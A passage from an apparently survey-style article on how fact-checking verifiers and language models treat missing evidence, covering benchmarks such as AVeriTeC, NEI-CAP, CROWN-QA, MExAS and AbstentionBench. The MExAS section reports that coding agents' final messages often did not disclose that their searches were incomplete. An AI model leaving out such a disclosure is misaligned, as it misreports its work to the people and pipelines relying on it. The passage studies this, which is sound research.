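| 2026: organisers' baseline (last) | 11 | 29 | 8 | 19 | 0 |

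Papelo's team stopped its system from ever answering NEI or "conflicting" because the underlying model predicted those labels too often, and the system still finished fifth. The two labels together apply to only about 15% of the 2024 test claims, so a system can never predict them and lose little. Dunamu-ml did best on NEI claims but finished 13 points behind the winner overall.

The 2026 figures for NEI are very rough, because only about 21 of the 352 test claims have that label. The baseline got four of them right, and the winner got none. Cao and colleagues partly blame the small numbers, but they also think current models have difficulty reasoning about insufficient or conflicting evidence.

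A low score on NEI claims doesn't necessarily mean the verdicts were wrong. To match the annotators' evidence on such a claim, a verifier may have to ask the same fruitless questions they did, so one that ran different but equally sensible searches could fail. Scores for verdicts alone are higher. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists several systems' accuracy on AVeriTeC's 500 development claims, and the best reached 75.2%.

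How a competition scores evidence can also change which team wins. The 2024 competition compared the wording of a system's evidence with the annotators', so a passage with similar wording but different numbers could score high. The 2025 competition used a stricter measure. The winner scored 0.33 on it, according to *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), while a team that would have led with 0.49 under the old measure scored 0.20. The leaderboard has no separate scores for NEI.

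For a sample of claims from 2024, people from the competing teams read other systems' evidence and chose their own verdicts. Where they judged the evidence insufficient, the systems had answered "refuted" 60% of the time, "supported" 12%, and NEI only 22%. The "refuted" answers don't show that the systems were inferring from silence, since nothing suggests that they had considered coverage. They may have learned that most claims in the data are false.

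Competitors also rarely face an empty search. The organisers supply a store of documents for each claim, averaging 955 documents in 2024, to spare competitors the cost of a search engine. They collected the documents by searching for the claim, for the annotators' questions and answers, and for altered versions with other names, dates or events. A store for the dam story would contain many pages about other dams. The organisers released the query behind each document for the training and development claims, but not for the test claims.

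Evidence can be missing from such a store by accident. One team found that for 297 of the 500 development claims, the organisers' software failed to copy the text of at least one document the annotators relied on. In the 2026 test store, the software extracted text from only 64% of the web addresses found by ordinary searches. If about a third of the pages are blank, a verifier can't conclude much from the lack of a report.

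### Claims that nobody has contradicted

Glockner and colleagues argue that the usual benchmark task is unrealistic because it assumes that counter-evidence exists. They contrast the Telemundo claim with the one about killing sharks for COVID-19 vaccines. No trustworthy page had contradicted the shark claim, so fact-checkers asked why people believed it. They found that it depended on the assumption that the vaccines contained squalene, which companies harvest from sharks, and refuted it by showing that this assumption was false.

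A page about vaccine ingredients helps here only if the checker knows that the claim depends on squalene. Glockner and colleagues call this knowledge a source guarantee, an assurance that the evidence is, or refers to, the claimant's actual reason for the claim. A source guarantee requires context availability, meaning access to the claim's original setting, which lets a checker understand the claim and trace where it came from.

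Another of their examples is a claim that people in Holland were protesting against COVID-19 measures, when the protest was about gas extraction. A report about a gas protest refutes the claim only if both describe the same event. A verifier that has only the text of the claim can't establish this by comparing it with the report, because the two disagree about what the protest was for. It would already have to know that the claim had the subject wrong.

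Glockner and colleagues studied 75 refutations. The 49 that relied on the claimant's own source all needed a source guarantee. In 35 of these, the fact-checkers attacked the claimant's reasoning, and in the other 14 they showed that the source was not credible. A verifier that can only look for direct contradictions would have failed on all 49.

AVeriTeC partly addresses this by recording who made each claim, so that a verifier can ask what the person based it on. That helps with a politician's misreading of a tax law, but less with the dam story if someone made it up, because there may be no reasoning to attack and no source to discredit. The checker then has only the lack of corroboration and the improbability of the event to go on.

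Glockner and colleagues also set two criteria for the evidence in a benchmark. It must be sufficient to justify the verdict, and it must be unleaked, meaning it contains nothing that became known only because someone checked the claim. Of the 16 datasets they surveyed, ten contained real-world misinformation, and none of those ten met both criteria.

MultiFC, the largest of its kind, pairs claims with Google results. Glockner and colleagues searched those results for telltale web addresses and phrases, and found evidence leaked from existing fact-checks for 69.7% of its 16,244 false or misleading claims. They then trained a small language model to predict PolitiFact's ratings from the search snippets, without the claims. It was right 59% of the time when a claim's evidence contained a detected leak and 23% of the time when it didn't. Such a model has mostly learned to recognise other people's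 fact-checks, which don't exist yet on the morning after the alleged dam burst.

To prevent leaks, AVeriTeC admits only pages published before the claim, but the 2024 document stores initially included fact-checks of some test claims. The restriction also makes the absence of reports weaker evidence that a claim is false. If someone posts about the dam at dawn and the verifier can read only earlier pages, it will probably find no reports even if the dam did burst. The likelihood ratio of silence is then close to 1, so NEI is the right answer. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a live search a few hours later.

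### The shortcut in NEI-CAP

FEVER supplies no evidence for its "not enough info" (NEI) claims, so anyone who trains a verifier on them has to decide what to put in the evidence field. They might leave it empty, insert an unrelated passage, or choose a passage that is relevant but doesn't settle the claim. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* introduces NEI-CAP, a procedure for testing how this choice affects what a verifier learns.

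The main experiments use SciFact, a benchmark of scientific claims. The researchers trained DeBERTa, a small language model, several times, changing only the evidence attached to the NEI (not enough information) claims. In one version, these claims came with a placeholder, a fixed marker meaning there was no evidence. In another, they came with near misses, passages that share many words with the claim but don't settle it. Supported and refuted claims always came with real passages.

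The hardest test had 54 cases in which the passage was related to the claim but human reviewers had confirmed that it was insufficient. The table gives the share that each version recognised as NEI.

| Evidence attached to NEI claims in training | Hard cases recognised |
|---|---|
| Placeholder | 0% |
| Inconclusive sentences from a predictable position | 0% |
| Unrelated passages | 22% |
| Inconclusive passages from a document cited for the claim | 68% |
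| Near misses | 69% |
| Balanced mixture of all five | 92% |

The verifier trained on placeholders made no mistakes with the "not enough information" (NEI) label on a test that also used placeholders. But on the 54 hard cases, it never predicted NEI and usually predicted "supported". It gave NEI an average probability of 1.3% on those cases.

During training, every claim with a placeholder was labelled NEI, and every claim with a real passage was labelled "supported" or "refuted". The verifier could therefore get the NEI label right by checking whether there was a passage, without learning to judge whether the passage was sufficient. When it was later given a related but inconclusive passage, it still chose between "supported" and "refuted", and the words shared by the claim and the passage pushed it towards "supported". Training on unrelated passages teaches a similar shortcut, which is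 to predict NEI when the claim and the passage are about different things.

Such training can also worsen a model that starts out well. Qwen2.5-7B, an older and fairly small chat model, recognised 96% of the hard cases before extra training, partly because it overused NEI. It recognised 1% after training with placeholders and 86% after training with the balanced mixture, which also left it better at identifying refuted claims.

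A placeholder-trained verifier would be dangerous to use on the dam story. If its search returned passages about a dam burst in another country, it might treat the overlap as support and confirm a disaster that never happened. If the search returned nothing, it would answer NEI, as it would for the school or any other claim, because empty fields were always labeled NEI in training.

Near-miss training fixes the first problem but not the second. NEI is the right answer in all 54 hard cases, so a perfect score shows that a verifier can recognise inconclusive passages, but not whether it would notice that a report was missing where one should have appeared. A scientific abstract leaves out most true statements about its subject, so a claim's absence from it is rarely informative.

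Developers also can't safely build near-miss examples by machine alone. When the reviewers checked 250 candidates for the hard category, about 11% were not valid NEI (not enough information) cases, some because the passage supported or refuted the claim.

### Where the strict rule is right

Saeed and Razniewski forbid their judge to count a claim as refuted just because the evidence doesn't mention it. They say a naive judge would do so and inflate the rate of false claims. This argument is strong because their program searches only for the subject's name, not the claim. The judge then receives either the subject's Wikipedia article or up to three pages from other websites. One example in its instructions is a claim that the Bauhaus influenced a school's curriculum. An article about a school could easily leave that out, and the program doesn't search for it elsewhere.

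The inflation would also be worst for obscure subjects. Saeed and Razniewski had a model write an article about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then articles about the subjects it linked to, and so on. Two links away from Bush, Wikipedia contradicted 1.1% of the claims and left 14.4% unresolved. Six links away, it contradicted 1% and left 43% unresolved. Counting unresolved claims as refuted would raise the apparent error rate from 15.5% at two links to 44% at six.

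Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the evidence gets thinner for obscure subjects and the model doesn't make more errors. Their data are consistent with this, but also with the model inventing more details about those subjects, since Wikipedia is unlikely to contradict an invented detail that nobody has written about. The strict rule avoids calling true claims false, but it doesn't show how many of the unresolved claims are false.

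Even with the rule, the judge labeled claims as refuted too readily. A human reviewer agreed with 82% of a sample of refuted verdicts based on Wikipedia and 70% of a smaller sample based on other websites, the lowest agreement for any label. Saeed and Razniewski attribute this to how hard it is to tell a contradiction from a failure to mention something. If a judge has trouble with this under an explicit rule, letting it decide how to treat missing evidence would probably have made the false-claim rate less reliable.

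The strict rule is therefore right when someone gathered the evidence without looking for the claim, when the sources leave out most facts of the relevant kind, or when the judge gets a packet of passages with no record of what the verifier searched for. In these cases, the judge has no good way to estimate how likely silence would be if the claim were true.

The rule is wrong for a nearly complete record, such as a train timetable. It is also too strict in the dam example when the verifier can show that it checked several news agencies and the local emergency service after they had time to report.

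A lack of sources might be informative for some LLMpedia subjects. In a random sample of 1,000 articles, 433 subjects had no Wikipedia article, and for 122 of those the program found no usable page elsewhere either. Saeed and Razniewski left these 122 out of their rates and acknowledge that this may bias the results. Many are probably just obscure, but a person or organisation the model made up would also end up in this group. The judge's instructions include an error category for things that don't exist, but the judge can seldom use this category because few pages state that something doesn't exist.

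### What curated evidence changed

Giving a verifier better evidence can eliminate the problem of missing corroboration, at least for claims that someone has already checked. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 language models, all since superseded, on 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had rated. For each claim, the models chose one of the six Truth-O-Meter ratings or "not enough information" (NEI).

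Each model answered once with its own knowledge and any web search it had, and again with summaries of PolitiFact articles from a curated database. The table shows macro F1 for some of the models. For each of the six ratings, F1 combines the share of claims with that rating that the model found and the share of its uses of that rating that were correct. Macro F1 is the average over the six ratings, and a perfect score is 1.

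| Model | Without summaries | With six summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with search | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| o1, a reasoning model | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o Search | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The summaries raised scores by 233% on average across all the tests. Without the summaries, reasoning models did only slightly better than ordinary ones. Web search helped OpenAI's models a lot but didn't help Google's, which rarely cited pages.

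These gains are less impressive than they look because the database included PolitiFact's article on the claim under test, and each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was among the top six 98% of the time, so a model usually had only to recognise it and copy the rating. Glockner and colleagues would call this leaked evidence. Web search partly shares this problem, since GPT-4o Search linked to PolitiFact's article for 46% of the claims.

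Copying an existing verdict works well for an old rumour that has resurfaced, but it doesn't help with the dam story on its first morning. DeVerna and colleagues note that they didn't test breaking news.

They also examined the roughly 3% of claims for which the database search missed the right article. They counted NEI as the correct answer for these claims and any rating as a mistake, and the models usually gave a rating. By this standard, a model that rejected an absurd story because no reputable outlet had reported it would be wrong even if PolitiFact agreed with the model.

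The models answered "not enough information" (NEI) nearly twice as often for "Pants on Fire" claims, PolitiFact's rating for the most ridiculous falsehoods, as they did overall. The database search also failed more often for these claims, so DeVerna and colleagues suggest that the models were responding to the lack of relevant evidence. If so, they were following their instructions to answer NEI when the summaries were irrelevant. It is still odd that the models were most likely to answer NEI for the claims that most deserved rejection.

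### Does any benchmark reward rejecting a claim on silence?

A benchmark that tested for this would need false claims, like the dam story, that no page on the open web contradicts. It would have to label them "refuted" because a true event of that kind would have left reports. None of the benchmarks described here sets out to collect such claims.

Of the fact-checking benchmarks, AVeriTeC comes closest to testing how models reason from missing evidence. It uses real claims and the open web, it records unanswerable questions, and its guidelines sometimes allow annotators to refute a claim because an official announcement is missing. But the published scores don't separate such claims from the rest. Another benchmark, CROWN-QA, tests more directly whether models can tell when a record is complete enough to justify a "no".

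Suitable claims do exist. In Glockner and colleagues' sample of 75 claims, fact-checkers refuted 5 for lack of trusted support. If that share held elsewhere, a thousand false claims from fact-checkers' archives would include about 67 such claims. Someone would have to read the articles to find them, because the ratings don't show why a fact-checker rejected a claim.

Once a fact-checker publishes an article about a claim, the web contains evidence about it. A benchmark would therefore need search results saved before anyone debunked the claim, but late enough that coverage would have appeared if the claim were true. It would also need a list of the places searched, so that a verifier could judge how much of the likely coverage the search would have found.

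The benchmark should also include true and false claims that received little coverage, like the one about the school vote. Otherwise a verifier could get a perfect score by refuting everything it couldn't confirm.

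## Can language models tell when a record is complete enough?

A verifier can use a list of the places searched only if it can work out how much those places cover. CROWN-QA, the benchmark that *When Absence Is Evidence* introduced in August 2026, tests this skill on its own. One example asks whether any paper at MLConf 2024, a fictional conference, had a title containing "calibrated retrieval". The model sees the same short list of titles in three cases, and none of the titles contains the phrase. If the list is the official index for the whole conference, the answer is no. If it is the top 20 results of a keyword search, the answer is unknown, because a matching paper could be result 21. The answer is also unknown if the list is a complete index of the main track, because a matching paper could be in another track.

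A justified "no" requires a complete record that covers everything the question asks about. Database researchers distinguish two ways of reading a gap in a record. Under the closed-world assumption, anything the record neither contains nor implies is false, which suits a train timetable. Under the open-world assumption, it is unknown, which suits an encyclopedia. Many records need the local closed-world assumption, under which a gap means "false" for the kinds of fact the record covers completely and "unknown" for the rest. An emergency service's log, for example, might be complete for major floods but not for blocked drains.

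A closed-world reading assumes that any true claim would be in the record, so it assigns silence a likelihood ratio of 0. An open-world reading assigns it a ratio of 1. The earlier estimates of 0.27 for the dam and 0.92 for the school fall between the two.

CROWN-QA measures two errors that result from choosing the wrong reading. The over-closure rate is the share of inadequate records for which a model answers "no", and the under-closure rate is the share of adequate records for which it answers "unknown".

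### What CROWN-QA found

The main part of CROWN-QA has 2,500 pairs of invented records about students, grants, medical contraindications, legal rules and catalogues. The two records in a pair have the same question and facts, and differ only in the description of what the record covers. One record in each pair is adequate. The other is partial in half of the pairs and complete for the wrong scope, such as a single track, in the rest.

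The researchers tested three fairly small models with seven prompts. The plain prompt asks whether the absence justifies a negative answer but doesn't explain when it would. Four others explain when it does, and three of those each add one instruction, which is to reason step by step, to answer "unknown" when unsure, or to review the first answer. The last two make the model fill in a "certificate" that describes the scope of the question, what the evidence covers, and whether that coverage is enough. The table gives over-closure and under-closure rates in percent.

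| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B: over | under | Claude Haiku 4.5: over | under | Gemma-4-12B: over | under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37 | 22 | 41 | 12 | 76 | 1 |
| Rule | 27 | 13 | 13 | 20 | 45 | 5 |
| Rule, step by step | 28 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 25 | 5 |
| Rule, "unknown" if unsure | 13 | 31 | 12 | 22 | 31 | 7 |
| Rule, with review | 9 | 42 | 17 | 13 | 52 | 2 |
| Certificate | 20 | 14 | 13 | 11 | 56 | 2 |
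| Certificate, step by step | 25 | 4 | 18 | 7 | 40 | 2 |

With the plain prompt, all three models over-closed more than they under-closed. This may be partly because the plain prompt doesn't define its labels, but Gemma still over-closed on 45% of inadequate records when the prompt included the rule. Telling models to answer "unknown" when unsure mostly replaced one error with the other. Haiku did best when given the rule and using step-by-step reasoning, but it got both records right in only 80% of pairs.

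The models did much better when the record was explicitly described as partial. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, they got both records right in at least 95% of the pairs that stated or paraphrased how complete the records were. They did badly when the only clue was the kind of source, such as whether the titles came from the "master index" or the "highlights digest" of a conference's proceedings. Across four of the prompts (plain, rule, rule with reasoning, and certificate), they recognised the adequate record 82% to 100% of the time but the partial one only 0% to 28% of the time.

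Qwen with the review prompt scored highest on these partial records, at 58%. But the prompt also cut Qwen's score on the matching complete records to 54%, and Qwen got both records right in only 14% of pairs. The prompt made Qwen answer "unknown" more often without making it much better at telling a digest from an index.

Ambiguous source names probably don't explain why these models usually answered "no", since ambiguity should make a careful model answer "unknown" more often. The names are arguably ambiguous, though. A "briefing summary" is plainly selective, but a "system of record" could have gaps too. The correct answers come from the benchmark's design rather than a panel of readers, although the researchers checked a sample by hand.

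Adding step-by-step reasoning to the rule raised overall accuracy by 4 points for Qwen, 6 for Haiku and 10 for Gemma. But Qwen became 11 points less accurate on records with the wrong scope, and both Qwen and Haiku got slightly worse at recognising from the kind of source that coverage was partial. Some pairs mention a complete source, but the displayed facts come from a different one. Adding reasoning to the certificate made Haiku 37 points less accurate on the partial records in these pairs.

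To locate the errors, the researchers checked each certificate's fields in order and recorded the first one that was wrong. In about 60% of the wrong certificates across the three models, the first wrong field was the description of what the evidence covers (72% for Gemma, 50% for Qwen and 45% for Haiku). Misreading the question accounted for about a quarter. This breakdown covers only what the models wrote down, which may not match how they reached their answers.

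### Real lists of papers and drug labels

CROWN-QA also has 533 sets of real documents, each with three versions of the evidence. About half use lists of research papers. In these sets, one version has the full title indexes of two official collections, another has the full index of only one, and the third has some titles from both. The question covers both collections, so only the first version justifies a "no". The table shows how often each model gave the right answer.

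| Model and prompt | Both full indexes ("no") | One full index ("unknown") | Partial list ("unknown") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rule | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen, rule, step by step | 89% | 100% | 67% |
| Haiku, rule | 99% | 33% | 3% |
| Haiku, rule, step by step | 100% | 98% | 28% |
| Gemma, rule | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma, rule, step by step | 100% | 94% | 3% |

Given the same rule, Qwen answered "unknown" every time and Gemma almost always answered "no", so neither model's answers depended much on coverage. Reasoning fixed most errors on single indexes, but Haiku and Gemma still usually treated the partial list as complete. The certificate prompt raised Qwen's score on partial lists to 92%, while Haiku scored 12% and Gemma 2%.

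The other sets use drug labels, where the partial version is a "Highlights" section marked as incomplete. With reasoning or a certificate, all three models recognised this at least 85% of the time. Again, they could use a warning about coverage when given one, but often couldn't come up with one themselves.

### What if the instructions state what is complete?

A developer could tell the verifier which sources are complete. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested whether models follow such instructions. In one of its 320 scenarios, a software service has passed its tests and may go live if it has also been approved, but the record doesn't mention approval. Each scenario appears with an open-world, a closed-world and a local closed-world instruction, so a model has to change its answer when only the instruction changes.

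DeepSeek V4 Pro got all three versions right in 77% of the 192 scenarios where the instruction affects the answer, and Mistral Medium 3.5 did so in 78%. Their overall accuracy was higher, at 94% and 96%, because many of the other questions have the same answer under every instruction. Both models were always right when the local instruction left the relevant kind of fact open, but they were right only 62% and 57% of the time when it marked that kind of fact as complete. In those cases, their errors were usually answering "unknown" instead of "no".

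This is under-closure, the opposite of the main error in CROWN-QA. The two benchmarks tested different models, so the comparison is loose. Perhaps a source name like "highlights digest" sounds authoritative enough that models answer "no", while they respond to a formal instruction to treat a gap as false as if it were a trick. A verifier could make both errors, treating a page of search results as complete and refusing to draw a conclusion from a log known to be complete.

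The errors also affected decisions. When the record justified denying a request, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked for more information 22% of the time. In another test, the instructions first declared everything complete, then limited that claim to a smaller set of facts. The smaller set still covered the question, but Mistral Medium switched back to "unknown" in a third of these cases.

Llama 4 Maverick got all three versions right in 99% of the scenarios that mattered, while Llama 4 Scout did so in 18%. So language models can do this task, but a developer can't assume that a particular model will. Belardinelli and colleagues tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and their templated scenarios are much tidier than the web.

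### Reading a page of search results

A page of search results contains only what the engine ranked highest, and it seldom describes what the engine left out. It therefore resembles the digests and partial lists that the models in CROWN-QA most often mistook for full records. Models handle explicit statements of coverage better, so a developer could label the page as the top 20 results for a particular query.

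But the label alone won't produce the right verdict on the dam. CROWN-QA allows a "no" only when coverage is complete, and a web search never meets that standard. Given only a results page, a verifier with a perfect score would answer "unknown" for both the dam and the school. It also needs to estimate how partial the coverage is, which means applying Goldberg's conditions about how reliably and quickly a source reports. It must first recognise that the page is partial, because a verifier that takes 20 results for the whole record will reject the school vote as confidently as the dam burst.

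*From Intent to Evidence* (2026) describes a benchmark with a looser standard. Agents have to conclude that a made-up report doesn't exist after a broad search finds no references to it. CROWN-QA would count this as over-closure. The inference is reasonable for a report that would have been widely cited, but risky for an obscure one.

*PhantomBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to invented concepts, infers that a generated term doesn't exist if it doesn't appear in a large collection of web text. A web search check flagged 4.6% of the terms as existing, so even a very large collection has gaps. The researchers also noticed that web search often helped commercial chatbots abstain on invented terms, probably because the search returned no matches.

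But many search tools never return an empty page. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) removed from a Wikipedia index the passages that answered 557 questions, then let language models search the rest. The tool still returned its five best matches, and the models often answered from irrelevant text. The researchers then replaced those results with a message saying that the tool had found nothing reliable and that the index might lack the information. Abstention rose from 23% to 97% on average for two Qwen3 models, and from 28% to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

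The message had little effect on the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which abstained 3% of the time on average after it, compared with 1% before. They answered from memory, and were right without any supporting passage on 39% of the questions. An instruction at the start to answer "unknown" when they had no evidence worked better, but raised abstention only to 17%. The questions were about established facts, so memory can help. A model has no memory of whether a dam burst last night, so it might give more weight to a failed search there. The experiment doesn't test that, or whether a model would answer "no" rather than "unknown".

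A verifier also has to distinguish a search that found nothing from one that failed. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes recording these separately, as an "empty match" and a "lookup error". Under this scheme, a lookup error never counts as a "no", and an empty match counts as one only if the source's coverage justifies it. For the dam, an empty result from the emergency service's feed would be evidence, but a timeout on the same page would not.

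### Do frontier models know how much they have searched?

CROWN-QA's results may not hold for much larger models. The closest evidence on frontier models comes from *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026), which tested whether agents can find every relevant document in a large collection. The ten tasks include finding all the refuted claims in a fact-checking dataset and all the medical papers that report a certain drug reaction. The researchers ran GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra in Codex, OpenAI's software for running coding agents, and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent. They ran each model 100 times.

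The agents were good at judging documents but poor at finding all the relevant ones. GPT-6.1-Sol found 63% of the relevant documents on average, GPT-6-Astra 70% and Opus 5.5 82%. The two OpenAI models usually read a small sample, wrote rules for picking out likely matches, and had a program apply the rules to everything else. In one run on 290,956 documents, GPT-6.1-Sol saw no text from 99% of them. Opus 5.5 usually divided the collection among smaller models that read it in batches, which used far more computing power.

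In 184 of their 200 runs, the OpenAI models' final messages did not disclose that the search was incomplete. Opus 5.5's messages disclosed that the results might be incomplete in 72 of 100 runs and mentioned a narrower limitation in 27 more. A model may omit this disclosure without having judged its search complete, but the reader, whether a person or the judge in a fact-checking pipeline, still gets no warning. *DeepSearchQA* (2026), another test of agents that compile long lists, describes the underlying difficulty of deciding when a search is complete without any signal that it is.

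These figures limit how much a verifier can learn from finding nothing. Suppose a true event would certainly have left exactly one report in a collection, and an agent has a 63% chance of finding it. Finding nothing then lowers a 20% probability that the event happened only to about 8%. With an 82% chance of finding the report, the probability falls to about 4%. The OpenAI models found 80% or more of the documents when searching a tenth of each collection, but only around 50% when searching all of it. Missed documents matter more for stories that a single local outlet might carry than for an event like the dam burst. Such an event would leave many reports, and the agent would need to find only one.

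Zhang and colleagues gave the agents a fixed set of documents and asked for lists, so they didn't test whether a model would draw the right conclusion from an empty result. A frontier model might do well on CROWN-QA, where the prompt describes the record, and still misjudge the coverage of a search it ran itself.

### Noticing that something is missing

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether models can identify what is missing from a copy of a text when they also have the original. The researchers deleted about a tenth of the lines or numbers from poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 71% on a measure that penalises both missed deletions and false alarms, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70%. Three of the models scored about 99% at spotting lines inserted into poems, but only 30% to 74% at spotting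 deleted ones.

Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism these models use to relate one part of a text to another, because a deleted line leaves nothing to attend to. When the researchers marked each gap with a placeholder, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 67% to 83%, and two weaker models improved even more. All these models are now well out of date. A short program can also solve the task, so a current agent that can run code could avoid the problem.

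*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a related problem in a more realistic setting, where language models check AI-written clinical notes. Review confirmed 32% of the suspected wrong doses but only 6% of the suspected omissions. Placeholders can't help because whoever inserted them would already have to know what was missing. The researchers used software to search for a better prompt, and the best one included an instruction to list items and check each of them. A verifier could similarly list the reports that a dam burst should produce, from the emergency service, the operator and two news agencies, and look for each one.

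Judging coverage is harder than the AbsenceBench task in one way, because a verifier has no original to compare with and must work out what reports a real event would have produced. It also has to decide what a missing report means. A verifier could correctly notice that the council's website has no record of the vote and still be wrong to conclude that there was no vote.

### Knowing when not to answer

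AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built from 20 datasets, tests whether models decline to answer when they should. Its more than 35,000 unanswerable questions include ones with no known answer, a false premise, an outdated or subjective answer, or too little detail about the situation or what the user wants. For example, nobody can calculate a dog's dose of a drug at 5 mg per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight.

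Larger models were hardly better at this than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it, and sometimes invented the missing details. Their reasoning often included doubts, but their final answers were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models contain internal signals that a problem has no solution, but their answers don't reflect this. These results concern training, so they don't contradict CROWN-QA, where asking a model to reason step by step usually raised accuracy.

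More recent models still differ widely in how readily they abstain. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, each with an option to abstain. They asked each question both with the right answer among the options and with another wrong answer in its place, and repeated this three times. The table shows how often each model abstained.

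| Model | Right answer available | Right answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 points on average. A model that doesn't know the answer should abstain whether or not the right answer is available. But ChatGPT 5.6 Sol's scores imply that it chose the right answer more than half the time when it was available, and it almost never abstained when that answer was removed. No Arctic experts reviewed the questions, so some of the options marked wrong may be defensible.

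A model's general willingness to abstain is therefore a poor measure of whether it abstains on the right questions. A further problem for verifiers is that abstaining is always correct on an unanswerable question, as it was in NEI-CAP's hard cases. Training a model to abstain more could improve its score on AbstentionBench and its verdict on the school vote, while making it more likely to answer "unknown" about the dam. CROWN-QA guards against this by pairing each record that doesn't justify a "no" with one that does, and training data for verifiers would need the same balance.

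## Can language models use the prior probability of a claim?

The right answers in CROWN-QA depend only on what a record covers, so a model can ignore how likely the missing paper was in the first place, but it can't ignore the prior probability of a news story. The earlier calculation gave both the dam story and the school story a prior of 20%, which is far too high for the dam and may be too low for the school. To apply Bayes' rule, a verifier needs a better prior for each claim, and it isn't obvious where it should get one.

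### Where does a prior come from?

A verifier could start with how often such events happen. Suppose that a dam burst kills dozens of people near a large city once every five years, and that 2,000 large cities have a dam nearby. (These figures are invented, as are the later ones for the dam and the school.) The chance that such a burst happened near a particular city last night is then less than one in three million.

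The frequency of dam bursts is too low a prior for a post claiming that one has happened. People are much more likely to post this when a dam has burst, so the post itself is some evidence. The share of such posts that prove true is a more useful prior. Researchers can estimate such shares by checking samples of posts, and *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026) deals with doing this for false posts in general. The claimant's record also matters, since an account that has usually been right deserves more trust than a new one.

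Each approach puts the dam story in a different comparison class, the set of past cases that supplies the prior. The table shows how much the choice of class matters, using the earlier likelihood ratio of 0.27 for an empty search.

| Comparison class | Share that proved true | Probability of the dam burst after an empty search |
|---|---|---|
| Posts about deadly dam bursts | 1% | 0.3% |
| Posts about any local emergency | 20% | 6% |
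| Earlier posts by the same account | 90% | 71% |

The story belongs to all three classes, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which one to use. The account's record is the weakest guide if its earlier posts were about traffic and weather. Posts about deadly disasters by accounts with good records would make a fairer class, but there might be only four such posts. A reasonable compromise is to start with the narrowest relevant class and rely more on a broader one when the narrow class has few cases. A verifier can also repeat the calculation with several classes and check whether the verdict changes.

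The way possibilities are grouped affects the prior even when nobody has any counts. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, discusses David Hume's example of a die with one mark on four faces and another mark on the other two. If the faces are equally likely, the first mark is twice as likely as the second. Similarly, a model that gives equal chances to "true", "invented" and "garbled" starts with a 33% probability that the dam story is true, while one that gives equal chances to "true" and "false" starts with 50%.

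A language model could supply a prior when records are missing. *Depth or Description?* (2026) combined the probabilities that four models gave for 15 attributes of 101 animals. The combined estimates were right 89% of the time and did much better than each attribute's overall frequency. When the models stated percentages instead, they were about as accurate, but their mistakes drew larger penalties under a scoring rule that punishes confident errors. The paper found no evidence, however, that the estimates for a named animal contained more information than its class would provide. A model's estimate for the dam story might likewise be an estimate for disaster stories in general.

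The paper recommends using a model's probability estimate as a prior and updating it with counts of real cases. For example, a developer could treat a model's estimate of 5% as if it came from 20 past claims, one of which was true. If 6 of the next 30 similar claims proved true, the new prior would be 7 out of 50, or 14%.

### How much is a "false" verdict worth?

The share of claims that are false also determines how far a reader can trust a verifier. Suppose a verifier labels 90% of true claims and 90% of false claims correctly. If *p* is the share of claims that are false, the share of its "false" verdicts that are right, called precision, is:

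$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p + 0.1\,(1-p)}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 claims.

| | 70% of claims are false | 5% of claims are false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims called false | 630 | 45 |
| True claims called false | 30 | 95 |
| Share of "false" verdicts that are right | 95% | 32% |

The verifier is 90% accurate in both cases. But when only 5% of 1,000 claims are false, 950 are true, and the verifier mislabels enough of them that its wrong "false" verdicts outnumber its correct ones by about two to one.

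Benchmarks made from fact-checkers' archives are more like the first case, because fact-checkers mostly choose claims that look false. Glockner and colleagues collected 20,274 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and 2021. The share of false claims grew after 2016, and by 2021 fewer than 10% of the claims were true or mostly true. If all the others counted as false, the verifier in the table would be right in about 99% of its "false" verdicts. That percentage could be much lower on a platform that ran the verifier on every post. A model trained on such a benchmark may also learn that most claims are false, and apply that prior to posts where it is wrong.

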